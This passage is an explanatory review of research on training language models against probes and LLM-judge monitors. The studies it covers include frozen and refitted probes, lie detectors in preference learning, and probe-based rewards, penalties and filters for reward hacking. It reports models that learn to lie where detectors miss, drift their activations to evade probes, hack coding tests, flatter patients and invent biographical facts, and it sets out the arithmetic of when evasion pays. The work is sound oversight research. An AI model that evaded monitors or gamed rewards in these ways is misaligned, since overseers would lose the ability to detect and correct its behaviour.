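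Either kind of pressure becomes stronger if the developer keeps refitting the probe during training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) worries most about refitting. Training against a frozen probe may fool that probe, but a researcher can probably fit another one afterwards. If the developer refits every hundred steps or so, the new probe soon detects each easy way the model finds to evade the old one, and training may favour models whose representations no linear probe can read. That could break other interpretability tools too. Nanda also expects refitting to make the training more effective, so the most useful version of the method might also be the most harmful to testing.

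One commenter on Nanda's post disputes this, arguing that if the model has already shifted its activations once in a way that a new probe could follow, it will probably do the same next time, so continuing with a refreshed probe is about as risky as starting was. Nanda answered that repeated refreshing puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable". Both can be right, because a small risk at each refit accumulates. If each refit carries a 1% risk that the property becomes unreadable, and the risks are independent, the risk over 50 refits is about 39%. Nobody knows the real risk per refit, or whether it stays constant during training.

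Another commenter made the opposite guess to Nanda's about gradients. The commenter thought that passing gradients through one probe would mostly stop that probe from working, whereas a model trained on reward alone would have to learn a more general way to avoid setting off probes, which would also work on probes not used in training. Another reply pointed out that many reward models already resemble probes, since they compute a weighted sum of a language model's last-layer activations, and that training on them hasn't noticeably harmed interpretability. Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiment with a reward penalty is also evidence against the guess, because the penalty was very effective against reward hacking and the probe lost only a little accuracy.

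### Frozen and refitted probes compared

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested much of Nanda's conjecture directly in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They used the strongest kind of pressure, with gradients through the probe. For each token $t$ of the model's own answers, the probe gives a score $z(h_t)$, which is positive if the answer looks harmful, and the loss is

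$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \max(0,\,1+z(h_t)) + \beta\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless requests close to those of the original model. The models received no other training signal for safety and started out willing to help with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and the other was an early Mistral model with no built-in moderation.

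With a frozen probe, the first term of the loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful. Their answers stayed above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, for every model and every type of probe. The activations had shifted across the probe's boundary, much as in the graph-paper example. Activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together, and within the first few steps the harmful ones had begun to cross to the safe side.

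Other runs updated the probe after every training step, using the changed model's activations on the same labelled examples. These models became much less harmful and kept nearly all of their general ability. The probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees over the run, which shows how far out of date the original probe would have become. Training each new probe from scratch worked about as well as continuing from the last one.

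Training with the updated probes did not teach the models to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were garbled, particularly Mistral's. The probe penalises harmful answers without specifying what a good answer looks like, so nonsense also avoids the penalty.

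Training against updated probes for deception appeared to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. Under pressure, it avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs 47% of the time before this training, 63% after training against a single linear probe, and 75% after training against 16 linear probes that it had to satisfy at once. Its answers stayed coherent, and the gains came from challenging false premises and admitting things the original model concealed.

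The researchers then fitted a fresh linear probe to each trained model to see whether the properties were still readable. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On models trained with updated probes, the fresh probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 or 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. On models trained against a frozen linear probe, fresh probes did just as well as on the original models.

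So Nanda was right that a researcher can replace a frozen probe afterwards and that refitting makes training more effective. Refitting caused little of the feared damage, though harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers when the researchers fitted each probe from scratch. The Tübingen and Zurich group reports that its readability result agrees with that of Wehner and Fritz (2025), who trained against toxicity probes by two other methods in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*.

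This is evidence against a blanket ban on training with probes, but it covers a narrow case. The training runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and Nanda worries about what repeated refitting does eventually. The main readability test also used examples from the same dataset as the probes' training data, not the changed model's own answers. It therefore shows that the model still represents harmfulness when it processes harmful text, but not that a probe would catch the model concealing a harmful aim of its own.

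The fresh probes also had a lot in common with the ones used in training, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* raises the concern that such replacements may share the originals' blind spots. A new linear probe fitted to the same labelled examples would probably share any blind spot that comes from the labels.

### Lie detectors in preference training

In those experiments the models were not rewarded for being harmful. The incentives in commercial training are often more mixed, since people may rate a reassuring lie above an unwelcome truth. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built this problem into their experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They imagined a company with many cheap raters who prefer a lie when they don't recognise it as one, and a few expensive experts who prefer the truth. The company runs a lie detector over the answers and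 sends the flagged ones to an expert.

Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. Only answers that directly contradict the background information count as deceptive, which makes the labels unusually clear.

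The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted on 5% of the examples. Cundy and Gleave could adjust its threshold to raise recall, the share of lies it caught, but this also raised its false-positive rate, the share of truthful answers it wrongly flagged. The probe caught about 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

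They then simulated the raters' choices with a reward of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that it catches, and trained models on the resulting preferences. In the on-policy runs, they first trained a reward model to predict the raters' preferences. The language model then wrote eight answers to each question, and an algorithm called GRPO reinforced those that the reward model scored above the group's average. In the off-policy runs, the language model learned from the fixed pairs of answers without writing its own. These runs used an algorithm called DPO, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

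The detector ran only on the fixed dataset and read the original model's activations. The model in training therefore couldn't evade it by shifting its own activations, and any evasion had to be semantic.

#### How often the models lied

The original Llama lied in about 22% of its answers. After GRPO with a detector that caught 95% of lies, it lied in 8%. With one that caught only 57%, it lied in 93%, and nearly all of these lies scored below the threshold used in training. The change was abrupt. Above about 80% recall the models were mostly honest, and below about 70% they lied in the great majority of answers. (GPT-4o judged which answers were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so the difference between 8% and zero may not mean much.)

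A little arithmetic shows that the lying models had learned something about the detector. If its recall is $r$, a lie chosen without regard to the detector earns on average

$$-1\times r + 2\times(1-r) = 2-3r$$

This exceeds the reward of 1 for the truth only if $r$ is below one third. At 70% recall, an average lie earns −0.1, so a model that lied indiscriminately would have done much better by telling the truth. Models that lied nearly all the time with detectors of roughly that quality must have learned which lies the detectors miss.

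DPO produced no such jump. At realistic levels of recall, the models lied in under 25% of answers, and one trained with a detector at 82% recall lied in 15%. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that GRPO lets a model try several answers to the same question and find out which scores best, whereas DPO gives it only one pair of answers per question. It's hard to learn from one pair what distinguishes a lie the detector misses from one it catches. A model that can't learn the difference gets the average reward for lying, which is lower than the reward for honesty when recall is above one-third.

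#### What the KL penalty does

GRPO also included a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a fairly honest starting model. When the detector's recall was about 70%, values of $\beta$ below 0.05 led to around 90% of answers being lies that the detector missed, and the lying rate fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. At the lowest values of $\beta$, the answers also degenerated until they all followed the same stilted template. When recall was about 90%, $\beta$ mattered much less.

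The standard formula for this kind of training shows why the penalty can keep a model honest. Let $\pi_0$ be the probability of an answer before training and $\pi$ its probability after training has gone as far as it can, with $u$ for an undetected lie and $t$ for the truth. Then

$$\frac{\pi(u)}{\pi(t)}=\frac{\pi_0(u)}{\pi_0(t)}\,e^{(R_u-R_t)/\beta}$$

In this experiment $R_u - R_t = 1$. Suppose that undetected lies start out one fiftieth as common as truths. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential is about 7.4, and truths still outnumber undetected lies by nearly 7 to 1 after training. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 22,000, and undetected lies outnumber truths by 440 to 1. The break-even point is about 0.26. (These figures are only illustrative, partly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers.)

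Cundy and Gleave's default setting was 0.1, so on this calculation even the models trained with 90% detectors should have ended up lying. They probably stayed honest because training never reached that point. As the detector improves, the data contain fewer undetected lies, so the reward model has less chance to learn what those lies have in common. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the true rewards, it learned this better, and GRPO needed a detector with about 75% recall to produce honesty, up from about 60%. They doubt that the reward model's failure to learn this pattern explains the whole effect, but they expect larger models to learn from fewer examples. A detector good enough for an 8-billion-parameter model might therefore be too weak for a leading one.

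On the other hand, lie detectors also improve as models get larger. This detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend in lying as size increased. They also doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for leading models, whose developers use increasingly weak penalties.

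#### What was left of the detector

The evasive models had learned to stay under a particular threshold, but many of their lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would have worked badly on the DPO model, whose scores were also high even though 85% of its answers were true. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional monitors out of training to check for evasion.

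Higher recall isn't always better, either. In a cheaper variant of the experiment, the company penalises every flagged answer without asking an expert, so truthful answers that set off the detector lose reward too. In preliminary runs, lying became more common again once recall passed 90%, possibly because the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacts to.

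The main design also relied on a lot of expert labour. With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, experts had to check about 55,000 of 120,000 answers. If the company had spread the same number of checks at random, the average reward for a lie would have been about 0.64, which is less than the reward for the truth. A model also can't learn which lies random checks will miss. The detector saves labour compared with random checks when lies are rarer than in this dataset, where they make up half of the answers.

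### When hiding costs more than honesty

The results of both studies make sense if training tends to take the easiest way to a better score. A model trained against a detector can keep misbehaving openly and be penalised, hide the misbehaviour, or stop. If it stops, it loses the reward the misbehaviour was earning. If it hides the misbehaviour, it loses whatever reward it gives up by disguising its activations or its answers, and training also has to find a disguise that works. Training on a detector should produce better behaviour when stopping loses less reward than either alternative, after accounting for how hard a disguise is to find.

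Nanda makes a similar point about training interventions in general. An intervention has to be extremely robust if a model can do well only by defeating it. It can be much less robust if the model also has an acceptable way to do well, because defeating the intervention then only has to be less attractive than that alternative.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a model that gives up undetected lies loses 1 unit of reward. By the formula above, the penalty for hiding is $\beta\ln(\pi_0(t)/\pi_0(u))$ for a fully trained model, and honesty scores higher if this is greater than 1. A stronger KL penalty increases this amount directly. Higher recall also increases it, because fewer lies go undetected, and makes those lies harder to find. DPO leaves the reward for a successful lie unchanged but makes it very difficult to learn which lies succeed. All three factors that Cundy and Gleave identified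 therefore work in the direction that the argument above predicts.

The Tübingen and Zurich experiment also had a KL penalty, yet the frozen probes failed completely. This is expected, because a KL penalty applies to outputs. It discourages semantic evasion, which requires the model to change what it writes, but does little to prevent representation evasion, in which the model shifts its activations across a probe's boundary while writing almost exactly the same text. Updating the probe made that shift ineffective, and because nothing in the training rewarded the harmful answers, there was little pressure to keep them. Requiring the model to satisfy 16 linear probes at once made evasion harder still and gave the best honesty score.

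*Toy model of activation obfuscation* tested a small artificial network that couldn't drop the behaviour, because its task required the feature that the probe was meant to detect. Although the researcher refitted the probe every two steps, a fresh linear probe ended up with an AUROC of only 0.62. Nanda had feared that refitting would cause this damage, but the setting was built to make it unavoidable, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to large language models.

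The argument that a model learns whichever is easier, hiding a behaviour or giving it up, explains these results well after the fact. It has a serious weakness as a guide to decisions, because nobody knows how to measure the difficulty of hiding before a training run. A developer can estimate how much reward a behaviour earns and count how many examples of it a detector misses. But whether the missed examples have a pattern that the model can learn depends on the model, and a more capable one will find subtler patterns. A developer who wants to train on a detector should at least be able to explain why evading it would be harder for the model than giving up the behaviour. Nobody can yet explain this for many probes, which read one direction out of thousands.

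Developers have more control over how much reward a model gives up by being honest. If they repair a faulty coding test so that an honest solution gets as much reward as a cheat, even a mediocre detector may be enough for training to produce honesty. Reward hacking is difficult to prevent because developers often don't know which tests are faulty, and until they find out, cheating gets more reward.

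## Using a detector as a reward, a penalty or a filter

A developer who can't find the faulty tests can still use a detector during training to try to catch cheating. The detector can read the activations of the model being trained or those of an unchanged copy that processes the same text. When it flags an answer, the training program can reduce the answer's reward or leave the answer out of the update. A detector for something desirable can also supply the reward itself. The developer has to decide how much weight to give the detector's score relative to the task reward. Two projects published in 2026 made nearly opposite choices.

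### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) describes how Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Gemma-3-12B, an openly available Google model with 12 billion parameters. Checking the facts in a long answer takes web searches, which are too slow and expensive to repeat for every sample in reinforcement learning. Goodfire therefore did the fact-checking once, trained probes to imitate the fact-checker, and used the probes during reinforcement learning.

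To get the labels, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with access to web search, checked about five million claims in the answers and found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers then had Gemma reconsider each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the attempted corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error.

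The researchers trained four probes on these labels. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When Gemma revises a claim, the correction probe grades responses that replace the error with a specific fact, and the retraction probe grades responses that only withdraw it.

In each training step, the model writes answers and the first two probes pick out claims that are probably false. For each of these, the model writes 32 responses in a separate conversation. An unchanged copy of Gemma processes the responses, and the correction or retraction probe scores them from the copy's activations. If $p$ is the probability that the response does its job, the rewards are

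$$R_{\text{correct}}=\text{clip}(p,\,0.1,\,0.95)\qquad R_{\text{retract}}=0.65\times\text{clip}(p-\lambda,\,0.1,\,0.95)$$

where "clip" moves any value outside the given range to the nearest end of it. Retracting is easier than correcting, so $\lambda$ rises whenever more than 40% of the responses are retractions. With $p=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a correction earns 0.8 and a retraction 0.455. The copy also judges the responses in words. Unreadable ones get −0.2, and vague ones, or ones that stand by the claim, get nothing.

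After 360 steps, hallucinations had fallen by 58% on 999 new questions. Averages over the three training runs show where the fall came from:

| | Unsupported claims per answer | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting the errors that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

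Most of the fall depends on keeping the probes running after training. Whenever they flag a claim, the system inserts a correction or retraction and the model continues from there. The model then builds less on its own mistakes and seems to become more careful, which accounts for the 35 points. Without the probes, the trained model would achieve only the 10-point fall.

Training doesn't account for all of the rest of the reduction either. The original Gemma already hallucinated about 31% less with the same probes and its own untrained corrections inserted. The 58% also includes a further step that adds only a couple of points, in which the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim and the system picks the best by probe score.

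Reinforcement learning improved on ordinary training with the same data. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma directly on the probes' training examples, the whole system reached 39%, but the model on its own hallucinated as much as before. They evaluated only one such run. In an earlier version of the project, they rewarded Gemma according to its own written verdicts instead of the probes, and it then hallucinated more.

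The probes were also cheap to run. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of the rewards for the first 300 steps at $3,818, compared with $344,064 in search fees if Gemini had graded every response. The probe figure excludes the one-off cost of the labels. At the same price per search, the labels would cost roughly $60,000, for checking five million claims twice in batches of ten and then grading some 660,000 responses. With that included, the probes would cut the cost of the rewards for a single run about fivefold rather than ninetyfold, although later runs could reuse them.

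The trained model also retracted claims too readily. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept it between 29% and 44% of the time. The trained model almost never did, which is unsurprising since keeping a claim brought no reward. This spoils about one true claim per answer, which the 58% already takes into account. In about 3% of answers, a bad retraction spoiled the rest of the answer. In one, the model discussed a real Supreme Court case, then said it knew of no such case and kept retracting whatever it said next.

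### What the unchanged copy tests

Goodfire's design rules out representation evasion because the probes read an unchanged copy of the model. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath describes this as one of two defences, the other being that no gradient passes through the probe. He calls training with gradients through a probe on the model itself an "extremely bad idea".

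The model could still have learned semantic evasion, writing responses that the probe mistakes for good corrections. Gemini's grades are the main evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale. Among the false claims that the probes flagged, the share that the model properly corrected or retracted rose from about 17% before training to 52% after it. Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so this check could miss errors that Gemini and the probes share, but the researchers also reviewed more than 500 examples by hand. McGrath says that when Goodfire pushed the training further, the model became incoherent before it learned to evade the probes.

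The researchers then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. At a fixed threshold and with corrections inserted, 85% of the flags from the false-claim probes were correct, and the probes' recall was 56%. Without insertions, recall was 61%, so training had hardly changed it from the 62% that the paper's full results imply for the original Gemma.

There was more reason to expect the reward probes to fail, because training had optimised against their scores. The researchers used them to pick the best of 32 responses twice, once with the copy's activations and once with the trained model's. In both cases, about 23% of the picks fixed the error and 32% or 33% retracted it. The paper describes this as a check on a single seed (one training run with its own random choices), but the results it lists for three seeds all agree to within a percentage point.

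Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* web page, a summary for general readers, presents this as an encouraging sign that developers can train with some interpretability tools and still use interpretability as a test set. The evidence is real but limited. Training had put no direct pressure on the activations in question, so the check shows only that they didn't accidentally change in ways that stopped the probes from working. It also couldn't reveal semantic evasion, because a response that fools a probe on the copy would probably fool the same probe on the trained model.

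The copy is also better suited to detecting hallucination than deception. Whether a sentence is false depends on the sentence and the world, so a copy can judge this about as well as the model that wrote it, but whether it is a lie depends on what that model represented when writing it. If the sales chatbot contradicts the service record, the copy can detect the contradiction because the record is in its input too. But if the chatbot has learned during training that customers never check mileage, the copy has not learned this, so a probe on the copy cannot detect it.

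Goodfire's founders are cautious about these risks. McGrath's first rule is to do no harm, which includes not spoiling another company's plan to use interpretability as its test set. McGrath wouldn't use the method on a leading model until trials had shown that auditors could still find hidden flaws in models trained this way. Given the current level of understanding, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, advises against using it to make models less deceptive.

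### Penalising a model by its own activations

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) attached their probe to the model being trained. This takes less compute than running a second model and is closer to how they expect companies to do it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, without a chain of thought, mostly on programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests, but it could also pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. They repeated every experiment with ten seeds, and without a detector the model learned to hack in all ten runs. *Steering RL Training* (2025) describes a preliminary version of this environment, in which Qwen learned to hack within 80 to 100 steps.

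The experiment tested two realistic detectors. The first was a frozen probe trained on general examples of deception. The second was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which read each answer along with a general description of reward hacking. Neither was given any information about this loophole. An answer that either detector flagged lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned.

Most runs still learned to hack. Models trained against the judge were slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse. The probe penalty had achieved a much better result in the preliminary version.

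#### Why accuracy was a poor guide

To find out what was wrong with the detectors, Wong and colleagues simulated others by flipping some of the true labels at random. The simulated detectors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, and a model can't learn to exploit their errors because they follow no pattern. The 90% and 70% versions suppressed hacking at least as well as the realistic detectors, even where the realistic ones had been more accurate before training. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness may matter more than its accuracy.

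The rewards suggest a second reason. Let $r$ be the detector's recall, $f$ its false-positive rate, and $q$ the share of problems that the model can solve honestly. If the code always compiles and every hack succeeds, the average rewards are

$$\text{hack}=3.5-3r\qquad\text{honest attempt}=0.5+3q-3f$$

Honesty earns more reward than hacking only if $r-f$ is greater than $1-q$. The model solved about 35% of the problems when hacking usually started, so $r-f$, the gap between recall and false-positive rate, had to exceed 0.65. The simulated 90% detector had a gap of 0.80. On test examples from before training, the judge's gap was 0.64 and the probe's was 0.41. So even if the model had never learned to evade either detector, hacking would have earned about as much reward as honesty against the judge, and more against the probe. The judge was right 86% of the time overall but caught only 67%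 of hacks. Some of the simulated detector's advantage must therefore come from catching more hacks, and not just from making random errors.

#### How far the detectors degraded

Evasion made matters worse. To separate its two forms, the researchers ran the probe on the same answers twice, reading first the trained model's activations and then the original model's. They call the difference in score representation drift:

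$$d=s(h_{\text{trained}})-s(h_{\text{original}})$$

Negative drift means that the trained model's activations get more innocent scores from the probe than the original model's do on identical text. Scores run from 0 to 1, and drift averaged −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12) after training against the probe. The models began with semantic evasion, and their activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant.

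An ordinary penalty was enough to cause representation evasion, even though no gradient passed through the probe. Wong and colleagues note that this contradicts an earlier study, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). Frozen probes can also lose accuracy when a model changes for other reasons, but here the shift was concentrated at layer 22 of 36, the layer the penalized probe read. Probes trained on the same data at other layers showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and slight drift in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. This pattern is evidence against the guess, made in reply to Nanda's post, that reward alone would teach a model to evade probes in general.

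Evasion of the judge spread further. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% over the course of training. The researchers then gave the same answers to three judges that had played no part in it:

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

A developer might well have held back one of these judges as an independent test, since they come from different companies. That judge would have lost most of what the trained-against judge lost. The intervals are wide, and all four judges used the same prompt, so part of the shared weakness may come from the prompt. Even so, using a different model as the judge is not enough to make a second test independent.

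More capable judges remained more effective during training, although all the judges had looked similar beforehand. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict improved results with Qwen3 235B but worsened them with GLM 5.1.

A more specific probe also helped. The researchers collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on those hacks, and repeated the runs with the probe as a penalty. The model didn't learn to hack in any of the repeats, and the probe scores didn't drift. In runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the scores drifted by −0.32, more than with the general probe. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have missed the drift.

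### How strong to make the signal

A weak penalty may not deter hacking, while a strong one may become the main thing the model learns from. Wong and colleagues measure the strength of the signal by "monitor reward dominance", which compares the average penalty with the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps, before hacking begins:

$$D=\underset{\text{steps }0\text{–}20}{\text{average}}\;\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}|+|r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

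Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is the reward for code that compiles and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward for passing the tests. Suppose the model solves 20% of the problems and its code always compiles, so it earns 1.1 points on average. If the detector flags 5% of the answers and each flag subtracts 3 points, the average penalty is 0.15 and $D$ is about 0.14. Doubling the penalty per flag, or lowering the threshold until the detector flags twice as many answers, doubles $D$.

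The researchers varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct solution, and also varied the threshold. They also tried a progressive penalty, which grows with the detector's score and so reduces the reward for nearly every answer. Stronger signals were associated with fewer runs that hacked or collapsed (a correlation of −0.65) and, with probes, with more negative drift (−0.24). The second correlation is much weaker, so signal strength alone predicts little about how far a probe will degrade. With the weakest signals, models learned to hack without evading the detector at all, because the occasional penalty gave them too little incentive to avoid it.

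Some runs with strong penalties collapsed, meaning the model ended up giving only wrong answers. This happened in 40% of runs with a progressive penalty at double weight, but in only 12 of 670 runs overall. When the penalty outweighs the reward for solving problems, a worthless answer that doesn't set off the probe earns more reward than an honest failure that does, so training reinforces the worthless answer. In the collapsed runs trained against probes, scores drifted by −0.62 on average.

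In one run, training against a probe made it worse at detecting hacks, even though the model never learned to hack. The researchers had set the probe's threshold low, so it flagged about 60% of answers at the start. Every flag was a false alarm, but each one reduced the model's reward. Over 400 steps, the activations shifted until the flags had almost disappeared, which seemed from the outside to be a complete success. When the researchers then tested the probe on a collection of known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% before the run to 48%.

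This is a single run, but it matters for anyone who hopes to use a probe in training and again as a test. The model had no bad behavior to conceal and still became harder to interpret, because false alarms train a model to avoid triggering the probe just as correct alarms do. The developer would have noticed the drift only by measuring it directly.

### Dropping flagged answers instead

Wong and colleagues also tried a filter, which they call screening. The training program ignores each answer that the detector flags, apart from the usual KL penalty. They trained with GRPO, which scores answers against their group's average, and a small example shows the difference. Suppose that the model answers one problem four times and the probe catches one of two hacks. Leaving out GRPO's rescaling, the updates are:

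| Answer | Reward before detection | Push with a penalty | Push with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Honest solution | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Hack that the probe flags | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Hack that the probe misses | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

With a penalty, training discourages the flagged hack and reinforces the missed one, although they differ only in whether the probe fired. Training therefore favours anything that keeps the probe from firing, including a shift in activations. With a filter, training no longer discourages the flagged hack, and the difference in reinforcement between the two hacks narrows from 3 to 1. That is probably why probe scores didn't drift in the filtered runs. But the missed hack still gets as much reinforcement as the honest solution, and models still learned to hack through semantic evasion. Filtering had no benefit with the LLM judge.

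Even when the researchers filtered with the true labels, four of the ten runs still learned to hack. They had defined a hack as an answer that replaced the test function and didn't also solve the problem. The filter let through some answers that replaced the function but solved the problem anyway, and others that replaced it but still failed their own version of the test. Replacing the function therefore became more common, and nothing in the training discouraged it, because filtering doesn't penalise answers. A filter has to remove the attempts that lead up to the bad behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, so Wong and colleagues recommend pairing it with a detector set to flag too much.

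Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a detector. Every unmonitored run learned to hack on the standard problems, of which the model could initially solve 20%, but only 60% of runs did on a set of which it could initially solve 49%. Doubling the length of training barely changed that share. The result fits the arithmetic above, in which a larger $q$ means that a weaker detector is enough.

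### Trying the lessons on medical advice and biographies

The researchers applied these lessons to two other tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks, added easier examples, switched to a stronger judge, and used the probes as filters instead of penalties.

In the medical task, patients asked a question and suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong, and it learned to flatter patients. An ordinary probe penalty made no difference. The improved probe design cut the rate of flattery by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but medical performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge design cut it by 23.2 points without reducing performance.

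The probe achieved this despite being a poor detector. At the chosen threshold, it caught 75% of the flattering answers in a test set but also wrongly flagged 48% of the non-flattering ones. Used as a filter, it therefore roughly halved the ratio of flattering to acceptable answers in the training data, but it also removed nearly half of the acceptable ones. Used as a penalty, the same probe would often have punished good answers.

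The biography task rewarded accuracy, writing quality and the number of facts, which had double weight, and the model learned to invent details. The ordinary judge penalty had no effect, but the improved version cut the rate by 86.2 percentage points and eliminated the behaviour. With that version, still only 32% of facts were supported, compared with 11% in the unmonitored runs and 49% in runs without the extra weight on the number of facts. The improved probe design cut the rate by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinated answers in advance, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became common. Filtering and easier examples made the probe's results slightly worse in this task.

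### Choosing between the designs

| Choice | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read an unchanged copy | No pressure on the trained model's own activations | A second model to run, and no view of what only the trained model has learned |
| Read the model in training | A view of that model's own representations | With a penalty, probe scores that drift |
| Penalise flagged answers | A direct lesson that the behaviour is bad | A reward for evasion, even when the alarms are false |
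| Filter out flagged answers | No drift in the probe tests | Lost training data, and full reward for every hack that gets through |
| Strengthen the signal | Fewer runs that hack | More drift, and sometimes collapse |

A developer who wants to keep using probes as a test has good reason to start with an unchanged copy or a filter, because neither measurably damaged the probes in these experiments. Both still allow semantic evasion, and the defence against that is a detector with high recall. Nobody has yet compared the two designs on the same task, or tried them together.

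The choice between a probe and an LLM judge is less clear. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review of earlier experiments, argues that probes give a better training signal than monitors that read a model's chain of thought. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, judges that read only finished answers did far better than probes on biographies and about equally well on medical advice, but models that learned to evade the judge used in training also evaded other judges.

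These results come from models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and from faults the researchers understood in advance. Wong and colleagues built the loopholes themselves, so they could label every hack, use the labels to choose thresholds, and see when a detector had failed. A company looking for unknown reward hacks can do none of this reliably. Even with these advantages, no method they tried fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance. Their judges were also about 60 to 250 times the size of the model they supervised, and a company training its largest model has no larger one to judge it.

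## Changing what a model learns instead of penalising what a detector finds

Penalties and filters act on whole answers, which training can only make more or less likely. But training on an answer usually teaches a model several things at once, and some researchers want to use the model's internals to keep the useful lessons and leave out the rest. This might work without a detector score that the model could learn to evade.

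### Learning arithmetic without learning to talk like a pirate

Goodfire illustrates the idea with a text that does simple sums in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training can't separate the two, because each step moves the weights in whatever direction makes the text easier to predict.

To see what a text would teach, Goodfire computes the gradient for the activations at one layer, which shows how they would have to change for the model to predict the text better. It then compares the gradient with the directions that a sparse autoencoder has found. If component $i$ has direction $f_i$ and strength $a_{i,t}$ at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient there, the component's score over $T$ tokens is

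$$s_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(f_i\cdot g_t)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative score means that the text strengthens the concept. In an invented case with one token and two activations, the arithmetic component has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, the pirate component has direction (0, 1) and strength 3, and the gradient is (−0.4, −0.5). The scores are −0.8 for arithmetic and −1.5 for pirate speech, so training on this token mostly strengthens pirate speech. In Goodfire's own example, the text also strengthened components for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So", which nobody had meant to teach. Goodfire imagines a language model reading the component labels for every training example and using a written constitution to decide which lessons to keep.

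McGrath says in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that projecting out the pirate direction, the obvious way to stop a model learning pirate speech, works very poorly. Projecting it out means subtracting the part of the gradient that points in that direction. Components that support pirate speech are spread all over the model, so if a developer removes the direction halfway through the model, training uses a later component. The training texts are still full of pirate speech, so each example pushes the model towards it again. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients.

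An intervention that doesn't work against backpropagation removes the training pressure to learn an unwanted trait. McGrath's example is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, then drop the instruction afterwards. A model that hacks with permission is following instructions, so rewarding the hack puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general.

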